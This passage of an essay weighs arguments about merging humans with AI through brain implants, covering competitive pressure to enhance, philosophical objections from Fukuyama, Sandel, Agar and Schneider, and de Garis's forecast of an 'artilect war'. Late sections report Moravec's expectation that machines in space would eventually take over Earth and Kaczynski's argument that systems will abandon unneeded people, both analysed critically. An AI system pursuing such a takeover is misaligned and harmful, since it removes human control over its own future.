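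Those estimates depend on athletes having followed slightly awkward instructions, and they don't show why anyone doped. But even if the true figure at the World Championships was half as high, more than a fifth of the athletes had broken a rule and risked their careers for an advantage that shrinks as more of their rivals dope. Athletes may be unusual, though, because they have chosen a career in which being slightly better than the next person matters far more than it does in most jobs.

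### When competition does not force anyone

Some benefits last even when everyone has them. Ball's essay in Hyperdimensional compares AI to writing, which he thinks made possible chains of reasoning too long to hold in memory. A person who can read doesn't lose that ability when her neighbour learns to read, and she gains more books. Suppose Ana's and Ben's implants also helped them solve problems they could not solve before, and this was worth 2 points to each of them. If both enhanced, each would now score 4, up from 3 at the start. In this example, enhancing leaves both lawyers worse off only if the lasting benefit is smaller than the 1 point each loses by enhancing.

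Some benefits of enhancement might grow as more people enhance. Musk told Fridman that people could communicate much faster if both had implants. As implants spread, they would become more useful to everyone who had one, but the pressure on everyone else would also increase, because people without implants would miss more and more conversations. Competition can therefore benefit most people while leaving a few with no acceptable choice.

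Rules can remove the pressure by penalizing enhancement more than it benefits people. In the game, any penalty above 1 is enough. With a penalty of 1.5, Ana scores 2.5 with an implant and 3 without one if Ben declines, and 0.5 with an implant and 1 without one if he enhances. If inspectors catch only one illegal implant in ten, the penalty must exceed 10 to have the same effect. Doping bans have also suffered from low detection. Ulrich and colleagues note that ordinary tests at the 2011 World Championships caught about 0.5% of the athletes, while they estimated that 44% had doped.

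The bans seem to have some effect. For *Would they dope?* (2013), James Connor, Jules Woolf and Jason Mazanov asked 212 elite track-and-field athletes whether they would take an illegal drug that guaranteed a gold medal but killed them five years later. Only two said yes, although the American physician Robert Goldman had reported for years that about half of the athletes he asked would accept a similar bargain. Thirteen said they would take the fatal drug if it were legal, and 25 said they would take it if it were illegal but harmless. The numbers are small and the answers hypothetical, but they suggest that a rule can restrain some people even when breaking it would guarantee them a win. Results in women's throwing events also fell after athletics strengthened its testing in the late 1980s, and no woman beat the 1987 shot-put record in the next 35 years. East Germany's state doping programme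 ended in the same period, however, so testing was not the only cause of the decline.

An implant would be easier to detect than a drug, because metal and electronics show up on a scan and do not leave the body in a few days. Musk has predicted that someone with an implant would soon outplay a professional gamer (Ma, 2024, *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a pro gamer*). If that happens, tournament organisers could scan players and exclude those with implants. The legal profession has no single organiser, so a country that banned implants for its own lawyers might see clients go abroad. Similar competition between states and companies makes AI itself difficult to restrain.

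These pressures exist only if the enhancement works. If an implant gave Ana no lead over Ben, she would score 2 with it and 3 without it, whatever Ben did, so she wouldn't buy it. She also wouldn't buy it if the lead were worth less than the implant's cost. And she would have to measure her lead against a rival who uses the best available AI on a screen, who would be much harder to beat than one with only his own memory.

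Present devices don't come close to giving Ana a lead over Ben. Noland Arbaugh, who received Neuralink's first implant in January 2024, used to tap a screen with a stick held in his mouth. According to Vance's *The Merge*, a profile in LIFE, the implant lets him move a cursor by thought. Merge Labs hopes to use ultrasound together with proteins that make neurons easier to detect, but Core Memory reports that most of the technology does not yet exist in a form that could go into a medical device. No current gene therapy could spread the proteins widely enough through the brain, and making enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Alex Blania, another of the company's founders, says the work will probably take many years.

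People might compete over something that doesn't work if they believed it did. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues tested this kind of belief about stimulants in *Not so smart?* (2023). Forty healthy volunteers took three different drugs and a placebo on separate occasions, and tried to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit within a weight limit. On the drugs they worked harder but made worse choices. A student who noticed she was working harder might easily conclude that the pill had helped, and tell her friends. But a pill is easy to try, and most people would want much better evidence before agreeing to brain surgery.

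If a useful enhancement did arrive, governments could still protect people who declined it, as Ball hopes. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *We have the right to be purely human without mods* (2026), one contributor claims this protection as a right and warns that the rich will get smarter and stronger while others fall behind. Some places already grant part of such a right. Wisconsin, for example, made it illegal in 2006 to require anyone to have a microchip implant. Such a law would stop Ana's employer from ordering her to have the operation, but clients could still prefer Ben.

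## The view that merging should be refused

A cheaper or more useful implant would solve Ana and Ben's problem, but several philosophers think people should refuse some enhancements even if they are safe, affordable and effective. They worry about the effects on equality, on people's values and on how people regard their talents, and about whether a person would survive the change at all.

Some of these writers were discussing genetic modification and drugs, so their arguments apply only loosely to brain implants. The arguments are also about what people do to themselves, and don't settle whether companies should build superhuman AI.

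### Equal rights and unequal abilities

In 2004 the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked eight intellectuals which idea most threatened humanity. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama chose transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits with technology. In *Transhumanism*, Fukuyama (2004) argues that equality might be the first thing it harms. Advanced societies slowly came to accept that being human entitles a person to equal rights. He thinks this depends on a belief that everyone shares a human essence, which matters more than differences in skin colour, beauty or intelligence. Transhumanists want to modify that essence. He asks what rights people will claim if they make themselves superior, and what rights everyone else will have.

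In a reply also called *Transhumanism*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) denies that rights depend on a human essence. He points out that the welfare of some nonhuman animals matters too. A person who altered her brain would still be able to suffer and make plans, so she would still have a claim to rights.

That protects enhanced people, but Fukuyama is at least as worried about the unenhanced. His essay begins its discussion of equality with Thomas Jefferson's line that all men are created equal. Jefferson gave a good answer to Fukuyama's worry in an 1809 letter about the abilities of Black people. He wrote that their degree of talent was no measure of their rights, just as Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord of other people's property or persons. On this view, one person's better memory would not reduce anyone else's rights.

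But Jefferson went on enslaving people after he wrote that letter, and a sound principle does not protect anyone if the people in power ignore it. *All Too Human*, a review of Fukuyama's earlier book in In These Times, describes his fear that enhanced people would see themselves as natural aristocrats. They might believe this even though Bostrom's reply shows that they would be wrong.

Societies already tie some rights to ability. Ten-year-olds can't vote or take out a mortgage, mainly because adults doubt their judgement. Enhanced lawmakers might sincerely come to see unenhanced adults the same way. Those adults could answer that they manage mortgages as well as they ever did. But if enhanced bankers wrote contracts that only enhanced customers could follow, unenhanced adults would need either simpler contracts or a guardian. They could keep equal rights only if somebody kept the rules simple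 enough for everyone to use.

Fukuyama also argues that good and bad traits are so closely connected that nobody can predict the result of changing one. He thinks people who never felt jealous would never feel love either. He gives no evidence for that example, but brain implants provide some evidence for the general point, since deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease has made some patients impulsive or manic. Doctors can often correct these side effects by adjusting the current, so they are a better argument for reversible devices than for refusing all devices.

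### Accepting what is given

The political philosopher Michael Sandel thinks inequality is not the main problem with enhancement. In *The Case Against Perfection*, Sandel (2004) rejects several popular objections before giving his own. Enhanced athletes might have an unfair advantage, but some athletes already have better genes than others. Parents who choose a child's genes do not take away the child's freedom to choose them, because nobody chooses their own genes. If poor families cannot afford an enhancement, the government could subsidise it.

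Sandel is troubled by the wish to master human nature. He thinks people should see their talents partly as gifts that they did not earn and cannot fully control. He does not object to medicine, since healing allows natural abilities to flourish. An implant to treat Parkinson's disease would therefore be acceptable, but one that gave a healthy person a perfect memory probably would not.

Sandel expects the loss of this attitude to change how people treat one another. A basketball coach can now blame a player for standing in the wrong place, but in future might blame him for being too short. Clients who now forgive a lawyer for forgetting a detail might ask why she had no implant. He also thinks successful people share their wealth partly because they know they were lucky. If they had designed their own talents, they might think they deserved everything they had.

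The philosopher Guy Kahane (2011) replies in *Mastery Without Mystery* that Sandel confuses mastery with wilfulness. Someone who wants the world to obey his every whim recognises nothing outside his own will, but Kahane points out that a person who tries to make things better accepts a standard she did not invent and has to work with a world that resists her. He adds that banning a technology to leave more to chance would itself be a way of controlling what happens.

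Kahane's reply is convincing about the attitude, but it does not address the prediction about blame. Sandel has some evidence for that prediction. He reports that players on some professional teams criticised teammates who took the field without stimulants for "playing naked". His prediction about sharing is weaker, because a woman with an implant would still owe her memory to engineers, surgeons and whoever paid for it, so she would have been lucky too. Governments can also require people to share risks. Sandel worried that genetic tests would let healthy people leave insurance pools. In 2008 the United States barred health insurers from using such tests to set premiums, though the law does not cover life insurance.

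Sandel objects to a motive, so his argument counts more against some implants than others. He calls stimulants "a bid for compliance" with a competitive society. That would describe Ana if she got an implant only to keep up with Ben, but not a retired teacher who wanted a better memory to read Chinese poetry. His argument is a stronger objection to the race between the lawyers than to enhancement itself.

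### Values that might not survive the change

Nicholas Agar, a philosopher from New Zealand, opposes radical enhancement, which would take people's abilities far past anything a human can now do. He does not object to moderate enhancement, which would raise them to the best human levels or slightly beyond. John Danaher explains on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), that Agar is asking whether enhancement is good for the person who has it, not whether society should allow it.

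Agar argues in *Humanity's End* that the value of an experience depends partly on one's species. People enjoy friendships, games and novels that suit minds like theirs. Musk thought that, for a fast enough AI, talking to humans would be like talking to a tree. If a woman merged with such a system and her children did not, talking to them might feel like that to her. She might gain pleasures that no human can imagine, but Philosophical Disquisitions reports that Agar thinks people do better to stay with the goods that excite their imaginations now.

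She might not miss what she had lost, which Agar thinks makes things worse. He uses the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over people while they sleep. In his use of the film, as described in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Truly Human Enhancement*, the victims keep their memories but take on the aliens' values, so they might sincerely recommend the change to their friends. If radical enhancement works like this, a survey showing that everyone who had it was delighted would be poor evidence that anyone else should want it.

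Growing up also changes people's values, and hardly anyone thinks children should avoid it. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord make this comparison in *The Reversal Test* (2006) and suggest that adults might benefit from continuing to grow. Agar could answer that the first radically enhanced people would have nobody to tell them what enhancement is like, whereas a child has parents who can describe adulthood in terms she partly understands.

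Another reply is that a radical enhancement could be made up of many moderate ones. If each operation doubled a person's memory, ten operations would multiply it by 1,024, and she might understand and welcome each doubling before it happened. But small losses can add up. Someone who loses touch with one of her ten closest friends every year may hardly notice any single loss, and have none left after ten years. Going slowly does give someone being enhanced the chance to stop, provided she still cares enough about what she is losing to want to.

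### Whether the person would survive

The woman in Agar's example still exists after her enhancement, but Susan Schneider thinks that a person who replaces enough of her brain may cease to exist. Schneider, who rejected the claim that humans must merge to survive as a species, examines Kurzweil's view in her 2019 book *Artificial You*. He holds that a person is a pattern of information, which could continue in a different material.

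Copying is a problem for the view that having the same pattern makes someone the same person. Suppose a scanner records a woman's brain without harming her and loads its pattern into a computer. She is still sitting in the clinic, so the upload must be somebody else, even though it has the same pattern. A defender could add that the pattern must continue without a break, but enhancement is supposed to change the pattern. The defender would then have to explain how much it can change before the original person is gone. Schneider does not claim to know the answer, so she recommends caution.

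The best reply is the gradual-replacement argument. Chalmers used a version of it in 2010 to defend gradual uploading:

1. Surgeons replace 1% of a woman's brain with a device that does exactly the same job. She survives, just as people survive losing a few neurons.
2. A month later they replace another 1%. If she was alive before such a small replacement, she is alive after it.
3. They repeat this every month. Since she survives each replacement, she survives all 100.
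4. Her brain is now entirely artificial, so a person can survive the replacement of her whole brain.

Someone who agrees with Schneider can reject the second step. By the same reasoning, a man with a full head of hair could never go bald, because losing one hair never makes anyone bald. Yet men do go bald, even though nobody can say which hair made the difference. The woman might likewise cease to exist gradually over several years, with no particular month in which she died.

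Chalmers has a good answer to this comparison. A balding man looks different after he loses enough hairs, but the woman behaves exactly as she did before, and if Chalmers is right about consciousness, her experience is unchanged too. Only the material is different, so the dispute is about whether a person has to be made of living tissue. Philosophers who think each of us is a biological organism say yes, and the argument gives them no independent reason to change their minds.

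Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only devices that copy what the neurons did. Kurzweil wants devices that do far more, so Schneider's question about how much the pattern can change would remain. But her worry hardly applies to an implant that adds to the brain and leaves it intact. People could accept many such implants before they had to settle the question.

Agar would stop in much the same place. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (2011), he expects people to replace peripheral parts of the brain, such as those that process vision, but to keep the parts responsible for conscious thought. He treats full uploading as a bet on whether computers can be conscious. If they can, the person who uploads gains a longer life and a better mind. If they can't, she dies, and a machine with no experiences replaces her. Agar thinks even someone 80% confident that computers can think should refuse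 to upload.

According to an article on the IEET website, the philosopher Neil Levy objects that Agar's principle of choice cannot properly guide action. Suppose death has a value of 0 and a long life with a biological brain has a value of 100. If the chance of surviving uploading is 80%, uploading is the better bet when life as an upload is worth more than 125, because 0.8 × 125 = 100. Kurzweil would presumably put the value much higher. Agar's advice therefore holds only if the risk of death is real and the extra benefits of uploading are fairly small.

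A dying patient would have much less to lose. If her remaining life were worth only 1, uploading would be the better bet at any value above 1.25. Agar grants that such a patient might reasonably take the risk, but thinks medicine may have cured the main fatal diseases by the time anyone can upload. If it has not, patients might be the first to upload, as they were the first to receive implants. In his essay *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth imagines people a century from now asking why their grandparents chose to die instead. But The New Atlantis reports that the transhumanist philosopher Patrick Hopkins thinks uploading will not work.

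### Would it be better to be less intelligent?

Bostrom and Ord suspect that many objections to enhancement come from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. They cite a study of two groups of California electricity customers, one with reliable service and the other with unreliable service at lower rates. When researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability, about 60% of the first group and 58% of the second chose what they already had. Fewer than 6% of either group chose what the other had.

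Bostrom and Ord propose the reversal test to detect the bias in other cases. Someone who thinks raising intelligence would have bad consequences is asked whether lowering it would be good. Hardly anyone thinks so. The objector must then believe that people now have almost exactly the best amount of intelligence, which would be a remarkable coincidence that she has to explain. Evolution may not explain it, because it favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, which may not be what helps people live well today.

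The test also counts against the claim that intelligence is only a positional advantage, which implies that raising everyone's intelligence equally would benefit nobody. By the same reasoning, lowering everyone's intelligence equally would harm nobody. But a chemical that made every doctor and engineer slightly worse at reasoning would leave people with worse medicine and weaker bridges.

Some objectors would say that the present level is not perfect, but that changing it would cause too much disruption. Bostrom and Ord address this objection with a double reversal test. In their example, with numbers invented here, a city's average score on a reasoning test is 100. A poison that nobody can remove gets into the water and will lower the average to 95. Doctors have a safe and affordable gene therapy that permanently adds 5 points, so the city uses it and the average stays at 100. Years later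 the poison starts to disappear, and the average will rise to 105 unless somebody intervenes.

Almost nobody would put more poison in the water to keep the average at 100. But the city would also have reached 105 if it had used the therapy and the water had never been poisoned. Bostrom and Ord conclude that anyone who would use the therapy in the poisoned city, and would not restore the poison, has a strong reason to favour the therapy in a city with clean water.

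This is persuasive when the treatment costs very little, as they assume, but it can fail when the treatment is costly. Suppose each point up to 100 is worth 1 to the city, each point above 100 is worth half as much, and the treatment costs 3.

| Decision | Benefit | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat people when poison threatens | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| Let the average rise when the poison goes | 2.5 | 0 | +2.5 |
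| Treat people when the water is clean | 2.5 | 3 | −0.5 |

The city should use the treatment against the poison, leave the water alone afterwards, and refuse the same treatment if the water was always clean. It can do all this without bias. The double reversal test accounts for the burden of adjusting schools and laws to more intelligent people, because the city has to make those adjustments whenever the average rises to 105. It leaves out the burden of the procedure itself, which for a brain implant includes surgery.

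Risk creates a similar difference. Doing nothing is dangerous while the water is poisoned, and by the time the poison is gone, the city has years of experience with the therapy. A healthy person considering a new implant is in no danger without it and doesn't have years of evidence about its effects. Bostrom and Ord answer that the unexpected effects could also be good, and that more intelligent people might be better at preventing pandemics and other disasters. They are right that risk alone does not settle the matter, but it can justify waiting for better evidence.

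The test is weakest when enhancement would change the values people use to judge it. Five extra points probably wouldn't change a person's values, but after a thousandfold increase, she might prefer her new condition for the same reason the victims in Agar's film preferred theirs. Bostrom and Ord concede that their test gives a less definite answer about very large changes.

Bostrom and Ord's test only slightly weakens the four arguments for refusal. Agar accepts moderate enhancement, and Schneider is most concerned about extensive changes to the brain. Sandel would like parents to control less about their children than they do now, so Bostrom and Ord allow that he may pass the test. They also admit that raising or lowering the abilities of an average person would both make society less equal, which supports Fukuyama's argument. The test is more effective against people who think any increase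 in intelligence would be harmful but can't say why the present level is right.

### From a good argument to a prediction

Members of the public who call brain implants "meddling with nature" may sound like Sandel, but few are likely to be thinking of his distinction between healing and mastery. Bostrom and Ord suggest that the popular preference for what is natural may come partly from status quo bias. Other people have religious reasons that none of the four philosophers relies on. In *The Singularity Is a Mirror*, Morgan (2025) argues that a soul animates the brain, so a person and a computer could never become one mind. That would make merging impossible, which is different from showing that people should refuse it.

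Many people who object only to brain surgery might accept a safe injection, but it would not answer Sandel's or Schneider's objections. A ban based on Sandel's argument could therefore lose much of its public support as the devices improved, even if his argument remained just as strong.

Religious objections can fade as well. Medieval Catholic clerics warned that medical treatment betrayed a lack of faith, but most religious traditions now accept medical advances (Konner, 2007, *Our Bodies, Our Choices*). Fukuyama does not expect people to follow his advice reliably. He thinks they may "nibble" at enhancements that each seem reasonable, without noticing the moral harm. Kurzweil makes a similar prediction, but he looks forward to the outcome that Fukuyama dreads.

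Agar is more confident. He argues that uploading is irrational and says that people offered it are almost certain to understand this. But people often do things they have good reason to avoid. Many who think factory farming is wrong still buy its products, for example. Ana could agree with Sandel's essay and still get an implant because she was losing clients to Ben. She could also refuse one for an unrelated reason, such as a fear of needles.

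Philosophers can have more influence by persuading lawmakers, and Fukuyama and Sandel had an unusually good opportunity to do so. President Bush appointed both to his Council on Bioethics, which raised concerns about enhancement in a long report in 2003. Congress has not passed a general ban on enhancement since.

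## The view that supporters and opponents would not tolerate each other

Fukuyama and Sandel hoped to persuade people who disagreed with them, but in his 2008 paper *The Artilect War*, the computer scientist Hugo de Garis expects persuasion to fail. He predicts that people will divide so bitterly over whether to build superhuman machines that a war late this century will kill billions. De Garis had a stake in the dispute, since he was directing a project in China to build an artificial brain.

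### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

De Garis calls the machines artilects, short for "artificial intellects". He estimates that a human brain processes at most about 10¹⁶ bits a second, because it has 100 billion neurons, each with about 10,000 connections that signal up to ten times a second. He calculates that a handheld device storing one bit on each atom could process 10⁴⁰ bits a second, a trillion trillion times as many. He expects neuroscience to show how to make such a device intelligent, since speed alone would not be enough.

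He thinks people will form three camps:

- Cosmists want to build artilects, which they see as the next step in evolution and almost as gods.
- Terrans want to stop them, because artilects might regard people as pests and exterminate them.
- Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains.

His account of how the camps reach war has five steps:

1. Companies sell more intelligent robots every year, and the American and Chinese armed forces compete to build their own, so neither business nor government wants to stop.
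2. As the machines approach human intelligence, political parties form around the three positions. Some opponents murder the heads of AI companies and sabotage factories.
3. Terrans realise that people could never defeat finished artilects, so they must attack before anyone finishes one.
4. Cosmists follow the Terrans' arguments and arm themselves.
5. Terrans seize the world government that de Garis expects by mid-century and begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgs. The Cosmists fight back, and billions die.

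De Garis, who invented the labels, has never fully joined either side. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), he called himself both a Cosmist and a Terran. He wrote that never building artilects would be a greater tragedy than human extinction, but he also wanted to warn people while they could still prevent it. Other people can probably hold both views too, and those who do are unlikely to fight for either side.

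### Why Terrans would turn on Cyborgs

Some Cyborgs hope to prevent the war by having everybody become an artilect, which would leave no ordinary humans for artilects to threaten. De Garis thinks this plan would backfire because the growing number of Cyborgs would alarm the Terrans and make them attack sooner. If a woman connected the handheld device he describes to her brain, her own neurons would do about a trillionth of a trillionth of the processing. Terrans would see little difference between her and a machine, and would dread their own children becoming like her.

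That is a plausible reaction to Cyborgs as he defines them, but many people who might want an implant would want much less. The air traffic controller, who wanted an implant but also a ban on superhuman AI, doesn't fit any of the three camps. Neither does Kurzweil's Molly, who leaned the opposite way. De Garis treats opinions about implants and superhuman AI as if they always went together. If they don't, many people will have allies on both sides. The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset argued in *Political Man* (1960) that such overlapping loyalties make political conflict less bitter.

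### The closing window

The third step is the best part of the argument. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why a declining power might attack a rising one even if both would prefer a peaceful settlement. The rising power can promise to behave well, but nothing will make it keep the promise once it is stronger. Cosmists would find it even harder to reassure Terrans, because they would be making promises for machines that did not yet exist.

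Whether an attack makes sense for the Terrans depends on whether they expect it to cause fewer deaths than waiting. Suppose, with invented figures, that the world has 10 billion people and Terrans think waiting carries a 40% chance that artilects kill everyone. Waiting would then cause an expected 4 billion deaths. De Garis imagines Terrans planning a purge that kills only millions, which would look much better to them. But in his fourth step, the Cosmists will be ready. Suppose the war kills 3 billion people and the Terrans have an even chance of losing it. If they lose, the 7 billion survivors still face the 40% risk, which adds 1.4 billion expected deaths (0.5 × 0.4 × 7 billion). Attacking would then cause an expected 4.4 billion deaths, so the Terrans would do better to wait.

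De Garis's argument requires the Cosmists to be prepared and their opponents to strike first, but the better prepared the Cosmists are, the less sense a first strike makes. He could answer that leaders often expect a short war, as many did in 1914. He could also say that extinction is worse than the deaths it causes, because it also prevents all later generations. Either consideration would make an attack more likely.

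The Terrans might also have a third option, which is to agree with the other side that neither will build artilects and let inspectors check. De Garis never considers this. If inspectors could find four out of five secret attempts in time to stop them, the 40% risk would fall to 8%, and the expected deaths to 0.8 billion. De Garis's forecast about hardware would make inspection almost hopeless, since nobody could search the whole world for something that fits in a hand. But he expected storage of one bit per atom by about 2020, and no company sells anything like it. IBM researchers did store a bit on a single atom in 2017, but in a laboratory instrument at close to absolute zero. Developers now train the most capable AI systems in huge data centres, which inspectors could find much more easily. Better hardware and software might eventually make large data centres unnecessary, which could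 make an agreement harder to check.

The world government in his fifth step creates another difficulty. A government strong enough for Terrans to use in a global purge could also send inspectors into every laboratory. Without a world government, the rivalry between China and the United States might divide people by country instead of by philosophy.

Governments have previously had to decide whether to attack a rival before it acquired nuclear weapons. Only the United States had them from 1945 to 1949, and some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it built its own, but President Truman did not. In 1981 Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor and killed eleven people. These cases suggest that a government might respond with restraint or a limited attack instead of a campaign of extermination. But there are only two of them, and neither government thought that waiting might end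 the human species.

### Three wars and a vote

De Garis gets his death toll by extending a graph of deaths in major wars. He gives 1 million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second. The table below extends the trend to 2080, using 75 million for the Second World War and assuming a constant annual growth rate, measured between the dates the wars ended.

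| Wars used to set the trend | Deaths in a war in 2080 |
|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars and First World War | 2.2 billion |
| Napoleonic Wars and Second World War | 6.6 billion |
| First and Second World Wars | 56 billion |

The last figure is more than five times the number of people the United Nations expects to be alive then. His forecasts also depend on which wars he includes. He leaves out the Taiping Rebellion in China, which probably killed at least 20 million people between 1850 and 1864, and every war since 1945, none of which has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. Many historians estimate that the Napoleonic Wars killed several million people. Starting from 4 million deaths instead of 1 million would reduce the middle forecast from 6.6 billion to 1.6 billion.

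De Garis does not need the graph to estimate how many people such a war could kill. Existing nuclear weapons could kill hundreds of millions, and weapons late this century may be worse, so billions of deaths is a reasonable guess. The graph also provides no evidence about whether the war will happen.

De Garis bases this partly on votes at his own talks. He asks audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extermination, and each side usually gets between 40% and 60%. He concludes that such an even split will make the conflict more bitter. But his audiences chose to attend a talk about artilects and had just heard him describe them. National surveys in the United States have found that many more people want superhuman AI delayed or banned than want it soon. A large majority could try to win elections before resorting to a coup. De Garis also noticed that most of his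 listeners were ambivalent, so many of them may have come close to voting the other way.

Even a lasting, bitter split need not lead to war. For decades, roughly equal numbers of Americans called themselves "pro-life" and "pro-choice", and many opponents of abortion believe that clinics kill enormous numbers of children. The National Abortion Federation has counted eleven murders and about 200 arsons against abortion providers since 1977, but nearly all opponents have used votes, courts and protests instead of violence. The comparison is limited because Terrans would expect artilects to kill them, while opponents of abortion do not think their own lives are at risk.

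### Attacks so far

De Garis expected murder and sabotage to come before the war, so attacks on AI companies might be an early sign that he was right. There have been a few threats and attacks. In November 2025, Wired reported in *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices Following Alleged Threat From Activist* that the company had told employees to stay inside. The person suspected of making the threat had been involved with Stop AI, a protest group that said it was committed to nonviolence.

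In April 2026, according to the Associated Press, San Francisco police arrested a man they suspected of throwing a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home and then threatening OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors said he had carried a document about AI's danger to humanity. If their account is right, his motive was close to the one de Garis gives the Terrans.

Other incidents fit his forecast less well. American news organisations reported that someone shot at an Indianapolis councillor's home that same month and left a note against data centres. Many people object to data centres because of their noise or their electricity and water use, and may have no opinion about superhuman AI. In June 2025, people in Los Angeles burned several Waymo driverless taxis, which use AI, but they did so during protests against immigration raids.

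These cases can show that AI may provoke violence, but there are too few of them to show whether violence is increasing. If attacks happened at random at an unchanging average of two a year, about one year in seven would still have four or more, so a year with twice the usual number would be weak evidence of a rising trend. We also can't infer much about war from these cases, because exterminating the Cosmists would take an army rather than one person with a petrol bomb, and the main groups campaigning against superhuman AI work peacefully.

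### Living apart

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought that people who disagreed could separate. In 1988 he predicted that machines would match the brain's computing power by 2028, and he still considers that forecast roughly on course, according to Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026). Moravec's *The Age of Robots* (1993) describes a world around 2050 in which robot companies do nearly all the necessary work and people live on pensions funded by taxes on those companies. Human voters would control the companies through laws built into the companies' software.

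Moravec proposed a compromise that would let people improve their health, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up their vote, pension, police protection and right to live on Earth. In return, they would get enough money to settle in space and do as they liked. Moravec rejected a complete ban because some people would enhance themselves secretly, which could lead to "very ugly confrontations" when others found out. He also rejected having no limits, because transformed people might trample the planet. His compromise would let the air traffic controller have her implant, whereas de Garis's Terrans might count her as an enemy.

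However, sending the most enhanced people away may not reassure those who stay. In the mailing-list post *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, the computer scientist Hal Finney (1997) compared Moravec with de Garis after reading about de Garis's interview in Wired. Both Moravec and de Garis expected some people to build their machines in space. Moravec thought the machines would leave the Earth alone for some time, but de Garis expected Terrans to pursue the Cosmists and try to destroy them. If the exiles become more powerful every year, the Terrans still have a reason to strike early.

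Moravec himself gave opponents a reason to resist. *Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 Wired interview with him, reports his view that machines in space would eventually want the Earth too, and that humanity would not last long after that. He expected the takeover to be "swift and painless", and thought the machines might recreate people in simulations because they would be interested in their own origins. When Platt asked about the rights of people who did not want this progress, Moravec said they would get used to it, and that nobody would force them to buy a robot. But refusing to buy a robot would do nothing to prevent the takeover.

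Kurzweil also expected unenhanced people to live in peace, but on the same planet as everyone else. In 1999 he called them "mostly original substrate humans", meaning people who still thought mainly with their own neurons. He imagined that by 2099 a law would protect them and enhanced people would respect them as part of their own history. He expected them to be rare and unable to follow much of what was going on. Enhanced composers, for example, would write music too fast and high-pitched for them to hear.

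Kurzweil imagined opponents of implants in 2029 who could influence how the census counted people. A few would be violent, but they would achieve nothing. By 2099 most of the movement's successors would have merged with machines, and even a speaker for the holdouts would seem to have an implant. He therefore expected opposition to fade as opponents accepted the technology, while de Garis expected opponents to become more desperate as it spread.

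Kurzweil's peace is weak because unenhanced people could do little if enhanced people and machines broke it. The United States broke many of its treaties with Native American nations when settlers wanted the land. A law protecting unenhanced people might last for centuries, but only as long as enhanced people and machines wanted to keep it.

### People nobody needs

In *The techies' wet-dreams*, Ted Kaczynski (2016) argues that supporters and opponents of a singularity would not tolerate each other. He murdered three people and injured 23 others with bombs between 1978 and 1995, and was serving a life sentence when he published this argument. Nothing in it justifies the bombings. It deserves an answer because it does not assume that machines or enhanced people would hate anyone.

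Kaczynski thinks that competition favours governments and companies that put their own survival and growth first. These organisations now support people who cannot work, because they still need most of the population and workers would resent a system that was going to abandon them in old age. Once machines can make the necessary technical decisions more cheaply than people can, he argues, the system will no longer need people, and organisations that stop supporting them will defeat those that continue. He thinks merging with machines would only delay this. A merged person would keep her biological parts only while they were worth keeping, and she would lose her compassion if it made her less efficient.

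This argument assumes that even a small disadvantage is fatal in the long run. Suppose two states of equal size could each grow by 10% a year, but one gives up a hundredth of its growth to support people who produce nothing, and so grows by 9.9%. After a century the other state is only about 10% larger. Kaczynski expected technological change to keep accelerating, which would make the difference matter sooner. If both economies could double every year, the same sacrifice would leave the other state about 65% larger after a century. That might be enough to win a war, but the states could also have an agreement or strong defences. People who were no longer useful could also still vote for their own support, as pensioners do now, provided the machines obeyed the law.

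### What the law protects

People who refuse a technology already have some legal protection, mostly against being forced to accept it. The Amish, for example, do without many modern technologies, and about 400,000 of them now live in North America. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not make Amish parents send their children to school after the eighth grade. The Court relied on religious freedom and about three centuries of Amish practice, and said that a purely personal or philosophical objection would not be enough. A similar ruling might protect a church whose members refused implants, but it would not help Ana if she simply disliked the idea.

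The ruling did not protect the Amish from economic competition, which they handle largely by themselves through farms, small businesses and help from one another. Unlike Ana and Ben, they also have a community that makes many decisions about technology together, so members have less reason to fear that a neighbour will get ahead by adopting something they have given up. The Amish are a useful counterexample to de Garis, since their neighbours generally tolerate them, but neither side has had to worry that the other's choices might cause human extinction.

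Deaf people's experience with cochlear implants is closer to the case of brain implants. In 1991 the National Association of the Deaf condemned American regulators for approving the implants for children. Many of its members saw deafness as part of a culture with its own language, and did not think it needed a cure. By 2000 the association had accepted implants as one option among several. Most deaf children have hearing parents, who decide for them, and in several rich countries most children born deaf now get implants. Fewer children therefore grow up signing, although the law generally doesn't ban sign language or require implants.

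American disability law gives some protection against economic exclusion. Employers must make reasonable adjustments for deaf workers, and since a 2008 amendment, courts must ignore the benefits of hearing aids and cochlear implants when deciding whether someone has a disability. Someone who declines an implant can therefore still ask for an interpreter. Ana has no disability, so the law would not help her. Her position might improve if nearly everyone had an enhanced memory, because regulators compare a person's abilities with those of most people. But she would still have to convince a court that ordinary human memory was an impairment.

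Several American states besides Wisconsin have banned employers from requiring microchip implants. California's 2007 law also forbids making a job or promotion depend on having an identification device under the skin. Legislators were worried about tracking chips, so a court would have to decide whether the law covered a brain implant. Even if it did, a law firm could still promote Ben for winning more cases.

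In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require special protection for brain activity and information taken from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company that makes brain-reading headsets, to delete data it had collected from a former senator. These measures protect people who use such devices from the companies that sell them, but do very little for someone who loses work for refusing to use one.

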